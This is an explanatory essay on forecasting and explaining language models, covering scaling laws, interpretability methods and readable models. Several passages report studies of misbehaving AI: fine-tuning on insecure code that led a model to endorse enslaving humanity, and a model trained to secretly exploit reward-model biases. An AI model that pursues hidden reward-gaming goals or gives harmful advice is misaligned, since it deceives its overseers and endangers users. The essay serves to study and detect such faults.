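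Cheng (2026) goes much further, arguing in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that a language model's valuable abilities must be the ones nobody can explain. If people could describe everything a model does in readable rules, Cheng argues, those rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of hand-written program popular in the 1980s, and expert systems were much weaker than language models. But the rules written in the 1980s may have been much worse than the best possible rules. An explanation also doesn't have to be a list of rules for every case. Scherr's formula explained the response times of a time-sharing computer without such a list.

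### Forecasting the average error

The most successful forecasts about language models concern their loss, which is their average error in predicting the next fragment of text. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The most widely used form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

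In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models, the largest of which had about 16 billion weights. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind already had a much larger model, Gopher. The computing that training requires is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a similar amount of computing the team could train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. They called it Chinchilla. The formula gives these predictions:

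| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Text fragments | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted loss, including E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

A loss of L means that the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of e^(−L), which is 13.6% for Gopher and 14.4% for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla, once trained, did better than Gopher on most of the team's tests. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered about 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher.

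The constants are less certain than they look. Other researchers re-analysed the data in 2024 and got different ones, which roughly halve the predicted gap between the two models. An influential 2020 study used scaling laws to recommend increasing model size much faster than data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this advice left early language models, including Gopher, with too little training. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which weights to count and how carefully each team adjusted its small models.

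Lourie and his co-authors tested how much that adjustment matters. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights, fitted a scaling law, and checked it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate.

Good settings were harder to find for small models than for large ones. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. An engineer would therefore need about 16 random tries to have a 73% chance of a good result with the smaller model, but only four with the larger one. All of these models are very small by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors in a fitted law grow when people extend it to larger models.

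Researchers found scaling laws by training models, and nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents from a network's design and data. The forecast for Chinchilla therefore came from experiments done before deployment, much as aircraft designers learn about a full-sized wing by testing a small one in a wind tunnel.

### Forecasting what a model can do

A forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend.

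The pattern for a single task could also change with the details of a study. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different models and more answer choices. When researchers compared two sets of training data for answering questions in a conversation, which set looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

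Some of the 61% of abilities counted as unpredictable may still be predictable in principle. In one case the trend was missing only because the models were too similar for it to show. Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted an ability as predictable only if it followed a straight line after a simple mathematical adjustment, so an ability that appeared suddenly at a certain size didn't qualify, even if somebody could learn to predict the jump. They think better methods may help.

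The 2026 paper relies on a more encouraging finding from other researchers. If two models train on the same data and reach the same loss, they tend to have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. Engineers who have tested one model can therefore expect a new design with the same loss to do about equally well on the same tasks. But this helps little when a model reaches a lower loss than any before it, since engineers have no earlier model with the same loss to compare it with.

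### A surprise from insecure code

Training can also change a model's character in ways its makers don't expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to people who had asked harmless questions. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

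In another version of the experiment, the users in the examples said they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on those examples did not have the same effect, although the code was the same. It seems to have mattered whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

Betley's team chose the extra data themselves, and one person could have read all 6,000 examples in a few weeks, but they still found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a set of possible results, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than ones collected after publication, when many people would say they had expected the results.

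But the survey measured what researchers expected, not what they could have worked out with more effort. Once other teams knew about the effect, they predicted similar ones and found them by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They did this in laboratories, without waiting for public use.

### Theories of training

Jamie Simon and his co-authors expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They argue that researchers know all the equations and can measure every quantity, so the main difficulty is complexity. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a theory of training might similarly predict averages without following each weight. Simon and his co-authors work on such theories, so their optimism isn't surprising, but they admit that engineers still train networks largely by trial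 and error.

One of their best examples concerns the learning rate. Imagine the error as the height of a landscape, with training as a walk downhill. Near the bottom of a valley, the error is about ½sw², where w is the distance from the bottom and s is the valley's sharpness. One step of gradient descent changes w to

(1 − ηs) × w

If the sharpness s is less than 2/η, each step brings w closer to zero. If s is greater, each step overshoots zero by more than the last. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and each step multiplies w by −0.9 when s is 19 and by −1.1 when s is 21.

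In experiments, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists have since explained why training doesn't go out of control there. Real valleys change shape from place to place, and as the overshooting grows, it pushes the weights towards flatter ground. The theory predicts the path of the weights closely, but so far mainly for networks trained on all their data at every step, and large language models aren't trained that way. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises.

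The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, with more units in each stage. By studying networks of infinite width, theorists worked out how to rescale the weights and the training steps so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can then save money by finding the rate with a narrow model and using it for a wide one. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

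Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as the physics of neural networks and the study of their internal mechanisms as the biology. They compare research on a model's personality and goals to psychology, and put it furthest from their own work. Arbesman likewise thought complex technology needed both physical and biological styles of thinking. A theory meant to predict losses and learning rates could therefore succeed without predicting what Betley's team found.

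Some sceptics say that people needn't develop a theory because AI will understand itself before they do. The authors replied in April 2026 that AI working alone was unlikely to produce a theory suddenly, and that people would need one they could follow in order to oversee AI. The first claim looks weaker after OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that autumn. But if only an AI model could follow the theory, people would still have to trust its predictions about a new network.

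## Working out how a trained network computes

A theory of training might predict a model's average error without showing how the finished model reaches any particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a network turns an input into an output, step by step. They have all the network's weights and can calculate its output for any input, yet they learn how it works mostly by experiment. They observe the numbers inside the network as it runs, guess what those numbers represent, and change them to test the guess.

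Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call mechanistic interpretability "The Strange Science". Physicists observe something, such as the weather, and look for equations that describe it, whereas interpretability researchers start with the equations and make observations to understand them. These researchers can measure exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, but they lack an account of the procedure that the arithmetic carries out.

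Nearly all of this work can happen before deployment. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the network again, so a team can study it for months before anyone else uses it. Interpretability is observation before release, like a crash test, so it fits neither "from its design" nor "only in use". But it shares a limit with crash tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation of one model may not explain a larger system that contains it, such as a group of agents that copy each other's cheating.

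They also distinguish an explanation that predicts the right answers from one that describes the right steps. Suppose two pupils add up the numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in order, and the other makes 50 pairs that each total 101. Someone who thinks the second pupil is adding in order will correctly predict the answer, 5,050, but won't expect the answer to be off by 101 if the pupil miscounts the pairs by one.

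Researchers often say that some pattern of activity in a network represents a thing, such as the state of Texas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three tests for this, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

1. The pattern carries information about Texas, so an observer could use it to tell whether the input has to do with Texas.
2. The network uses that information, and does worse at its task without it.
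3. The pattern can mislead the network. If researchers insert it where it doesn't belong, the network makes the corresponding mistake.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

A method of explaining machines is hard to test when nobody knows the right explanation. Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) therefore applied methods from brain research to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. The study covered 3,510 of its transistors, each of which acts as a switch. Other engineers had photographed the chip, worked out its wiring and written a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

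Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this account they could recover from data. They simulated ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

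First they broke each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. A transistor may, for example, help to carry a digit in addition, and a game that never uses that digit while starting up will run without it.

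They then looked for transistors whose activity correlated with what was on the screen. A few switched on much more often when the latest dot had a particular brightness, though none of the transistors they examined was directly related to the brightness. Such a correlation meets only the first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's tests.

Other methods did a little better. One technique, which infers how regions of the chip influence each other, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, a store for results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the technique missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. They had found real structure, but nothing that would lead anyone to the student's account. A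 shortage of data can't explain the failure, since they had as much as they could want.

Part of the trouble was that a whole game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out, or had known that it contained adders and looked for them. Researchers who study language models have similar control, because they can write any prompt and change one word at a time. Knowing what to look for is harder. Nobody designed the inside of a network, so researchers can't use a textbook to learn what to look for or to check whether they have found it. A network may also have many millions of times as many parts as the chip.

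### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. When they gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". That answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or had memorised a similar sentence.

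The researchers first had to decide what parts to look for. A language model has two main kinds of stage. Attention stages move information from one word to another. Other stages consist of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and produces a single number, its activation. Neurons are the obvious parts to study, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Two neurons, for instance, could store three concepts like this:

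| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next stage multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If only A is present, A scores 1, while B and C each score −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, their activations add together and A and B each score only 0.5, so the method works best when few concepts are present at once. Someone looking only at neuron 1 would see it respond to all three concepts.

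To untangle such mixtures, the Anthropic team trained a second network to imitate the neuron stages with a much larger number of units, which they call features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Leaving out some detail, training makes this sum as small as possible:

(output of the copy − output of the original)² + λ × (amount of feature activity)

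The second term penalises the copy for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example "Texas". The copy of Haiku had 30 million features.

The copy and the original's attention stages together form a "replacement model". For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next word or fragment as the original in only about half of the cases on a test that left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore reuse the original's record of which words it attended to and add whatever correction is needed at each stage. These changes guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly, so the match doesn't show that the two compute it in the same way.

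Next they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributes to each later one. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. If "Texas" has an activation of 3 and its connection to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If "say a capital" contributes another 0.8, "say Austin" receives 2.3 from the two. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes about nine-tenths of the features. This loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

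In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The graph describes the replacement, however, so it gives only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the team changed the activity inside Haiku itself:

| Change inside the model | What it then wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
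| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" ones | Sacramento |

The researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland. The last result meets the third test for a representation, because the model makes the mistake we would expect if it used those features to represent the state. This is good evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut too.

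One language model's training objective was a poor guide to how it wrote rhyming verse. The model was trained to predict one word at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise until the end of the line. But when the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

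### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they mostly report successes. Even in the successes, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the replacement may have lacked the right features.

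The method also leaves out part of the computation by design. The researchers copy the attention stages from the original model, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why those stages moved it. Some of the checks are weaker than they seem, because when the researchers suppress a feature, the technique guarantees that certain nearby features will respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore put the most weight on changes in what the model writes, as in the table.

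They warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and that tracing would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time. If researchers trace the model and find nothing, the chance falls only to

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

The one-quarter figure here comes from the success rate on ordinary prompts. Nobody knows what the rate would be for a goal that a model had been trained to conceal.

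### Finding a fault that someone planted

Researchers can test their methods on a network with a known fault, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip with a known design. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described one such test in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. One team deliberately gave a model a bad tendency, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, partly because the investigators didn't know the answer. But it doesn't show that they needed the tools, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

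Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Sam Marks and others at Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. Marks's team trained the model on invented documents describing such biases, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Afterwards it also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents. When asked for a poem, it usually added a verse about writing the poem. After listing the top law schools, it might remind the user to call the emergency number if they witnessed a crime.

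The team found a feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short exchanges formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, but in only one when the team removed that formatting. Suppressing this feature and similar ones reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%, and the chance of the emergency advice from 42% to 6%.

The features did not explain everything. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because of computation that did not involve those features. It seems to have learned separately to mention chocolate whenever the subject was food. Lindsey and colleagues also knew about the hidden goal before they started, so their study is stronger evidence that the tools can explain a known fault than that they can find an unknown one.

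### Neurons or features

The features in these studies depend on the second network that researchers train to find them. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activity at one stage of a model into features and then approximately rebuilds the activity from them. Anthropic used one to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean researchers have not yet found most of them.

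Sparse autoencoders have been less useful than many people hoped. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott report in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a more basic problem. The method assumes that few features are active at once and that their effects simply add up, and it will return a list of features even if the network works differently.

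During 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions in terms of neurons could be as sparse as descriptions in terms of features, and traced computations through the neurons directly. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition, and that neurons were never badly tangled.

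In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs acquired them in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

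Whether a neuron's role seems coherent can also depend on whether researchers examine its inputs or its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a programme at Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to text about a password-cracking tool and text about the Bible. The tool is called John the Ripper, the biblical text concerns the Gospel of John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

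Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

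They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model raised its loss by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes needed to stay within the same limit. Larger models in a family could manage with a smaller share of their neurons but needed more of them in total:

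| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed for each word or fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | 286,000 |

At five seconds each, reading the descriptions of all 286,000 neurons for a single word would take a person more than 16 days without sleep. Most of the neurons probably do something routine, and a particular answer may depend on far fewer. AI models can also do much of the reading. But understanding each part doesn't guarantee understanding how the parts work together. Engineers fully understood every transistor in the 6502, and Jonas and Kording still couldn't recover the adder. Neurons with recognisable meanings are a better starting point than transistors, because "John" is more informative than "on", but researchers still have to work out how the neurons combine.

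### When more than one explanation fits

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to reflect the emotions. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small cubes. If researchers test 10,000 cubes, and each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, they should expect about ten.

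Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same weakness. Many of its methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some that involve interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One possible reason is that text has a lot of structure and a random network preserves some of it, so the explanations may describe the text rather than the network.

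A different difficulty is that two explanations of a real network may fit equally well. Suppose a tiny network should output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Its first neuron adds the two inputs. Its second adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's:

| Switches on | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
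|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher says the first neuron counts the switches that are on. Another says it detects whether any switch is on, and that the second neuron cancels it when both are. Both explanations correctly predict every answer. To test them, we can turn both switches on and force the first neuron from 2 down to 1. If it only detected whether any switch was on, the output shouldn't change, because 1 and 2 would mean the same thing. The output changes from 0 to −1, so the first researcher was right.

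Nobody can try every intervention in a large network, and some interventions give misleading results. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they studied. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, suppressing one may change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that that route does nothing.

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and compare it with specific alternatives, such as what the same method finds in a random network. This would take some extra work, but it would help separate findings from artefacts. Sometimes more than one explanation would remain, but if two hold up under every intervention that anyone cares about, it may not matter much which one people use.

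### Whether to take the network apart at all

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that reverse engineering a model neuron by neuron is probably hopeless. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce them to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone did, they say, we would not have needed such a large model. A shorter account would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

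The point about size is an argument against explaining a whole model, but not against explaining one behaviour. A lawyer can explain a verdict without reciting the legal code. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Someone who knows how Haiku names the capital of Texas has learned little about how it will handle a request unlike any that people have studied. Descriptions of neurons have the same problem. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in a language model called BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

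In 2021, Anthropic researchers hoped that reverse engineering might even help people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). A description that holds only for familiar text would not achieve this early goal of the field.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that the research has produced very little for the effort. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying parts of their Chinchilla model involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Tracing has become faster since then. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, the overall picture is usually clear within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer and training the replacement model beforehand takes a lot of resources.

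Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which finds patterns across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. This can change a model's behaviour without a full account of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues regard such methods as complementary to theirs. A researcher using a top-down method has to decide in advance what to look for, such as honesty, and would probably not have thought to look for "rabbit" at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot.

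Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved to a position between these two. It has largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now pursues what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. This should protect them from attractive but useless explanations, although it might lead them to neglect basic work that takes years to prove useful.

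Amodei is much more hopeful about the ambitious version. In 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, which he compared to an MRI scan. He also thought this might be too late, since AI could become enormously powerful by 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems with models reliably by 2027. (Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active and doesn't trace thoughts through neurons, so the comparison suits their approach better than his.)

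Late in 2026 that goal still looked distant, but the tools had begun to reveal things that ordinary tests could miss. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour in models that had received further training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained for that purpose.

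Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After such training, a model answers fewer questions about topics such as attacking computers, so the method has worked as measured by test scores. But they found that most of the methods they tried seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. This matters because someone may later find a way to bring hidden knowledge back. A company could run the same check before releasing a model.

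## Networks built to be readable

Researchers who analyze a trained network have to work with whatever structure training produced. They could instead restrict training so that the result is easier to read, much as Dijkstra wanted programmers to restrict themselves to programs they could manage. For some kinds of data, this barely reduces accuracy. For language, it has so far either required far more computing or left most of the network as hard to follow as before.

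### The case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, was concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. People often train an opaque model for these and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. Her argument against this has three premises and a conclusion:

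1. If an explanation differs from the model, it is sometimes wrong about it. If it never differed, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. An explanation can predict the model's answers well and still give the wrong reasons for them.
3. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and debts, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.
4. So people who make high-stakes decisions with such data should use a readable model from the start.

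The first premise goes slightly too far, because an explanation can be true but incomplete. The statement that a model never approves loans to people under 18 can be correct without describing the rest of the model. But if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about her case.

Rudin's example of the second premise is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. Race helped to predict the scores even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and they accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that their model was linear and COMPAS apparently isn't, so race may only have made up for a poor description of the effect of age. Nobody outside the company can easily settle this, because COMPAS is secret. (Rudin thinks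 people could read it if its owner published it.)

For the third premise, Rudin reports that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests in Florida data as accurately as COMPAS, which can require more than 130 facts about a person. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Much of this evidence comes from her own projects. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model, but that doesn't show that none exist.

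### A score that anyone can add up

One of Rudin's examples is a table for estimating whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 on release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release | −1 |

The published risks fit the formula

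risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 27%.

A judge can see that the table ignores the seriousness of the latest crime, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing a mistake, while one with three entries has a 3% chance. But the table shows only how the model works, not why people are arrested again or whether the police treated them fairly.

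An algorithm chose the facts and their points. It could give each fact any whole number of points from −10 to 10, with a penalty for each fact it used. With 20 possible facts there are about 3 × 10^26 possible tables of points, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them. A readable model can therefore be harder to find than an opaque one.

### Why a readable model may exist

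Rudin also suggests a reason readable models are often accurate. She calls the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set is often large because data are limited and many facts overlap. Suppose a model needs ten pieces of information, and two different facts in the data supply each piece about equally well. Choosing one fact from each pair gives 2^10, or 1,024, different models of about the same accuracy.

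If each accurate model had a one in 1,000 chance of being readable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 was readable would be

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

With 10,000 accurate models it would be over 99.99%. The weak point is that this assumes the models are independent. If every accurate model has to combine thousands of facts in complicated ways, having more models doesn't help. Rudin offers the argument as a suspicion. It is more convincing for predicting arrests, where a few facts seem to contain most of the useful information, than for writing English.

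### Pictures and words

An objection to Rudin's method is that it needs variables that people already understand, such as "aged 18 to 24". The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a short model that used only five pixels would be useless.

Rudin accepts that images need a different kind of readability. She describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, so people can see which heads it matched but not why.

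Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, base their predictions on named concepts. In the bird example from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), one network estimates from a picture whether the plumage is red, whether the beak is pointed, and so on. A second stage predicts the species from these estimates alone. If the first network wrongly classifies the plumage as red, a person can correct that estimate and check whether the predicted species changes.

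An estimate can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose the first network gives "red plumage" a value of 0.97 for every cardinal and 0.93 for every scarlet tanager. Both values mean that the bird is red, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. Correcting both values to 1 removes this extra information and may make the model less accurate, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some remains.

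Researchers can test for leakage by shuffling the concepts so they no longer mean anything. If there are ten kinds of picture, a model that relied on the concepts' meanings should then be right only 10% of the time. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a new design passed such tests, while an older one leaked strongly.

Some researchers think some leakage is useful. If the list of concepts leaves out what distinguishes two species, a model with a strict bottleneck can't tell them apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing everything through an incomplete list can make a model much less accurate. That is a fair reason to add a separate channel for the missing information, but not to encode it in the score labelled "red plumage".

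### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried making the network itself simpler, without choosing any concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

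The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily do the task without it.

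They traced one circuit completely. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with a double one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention stage uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

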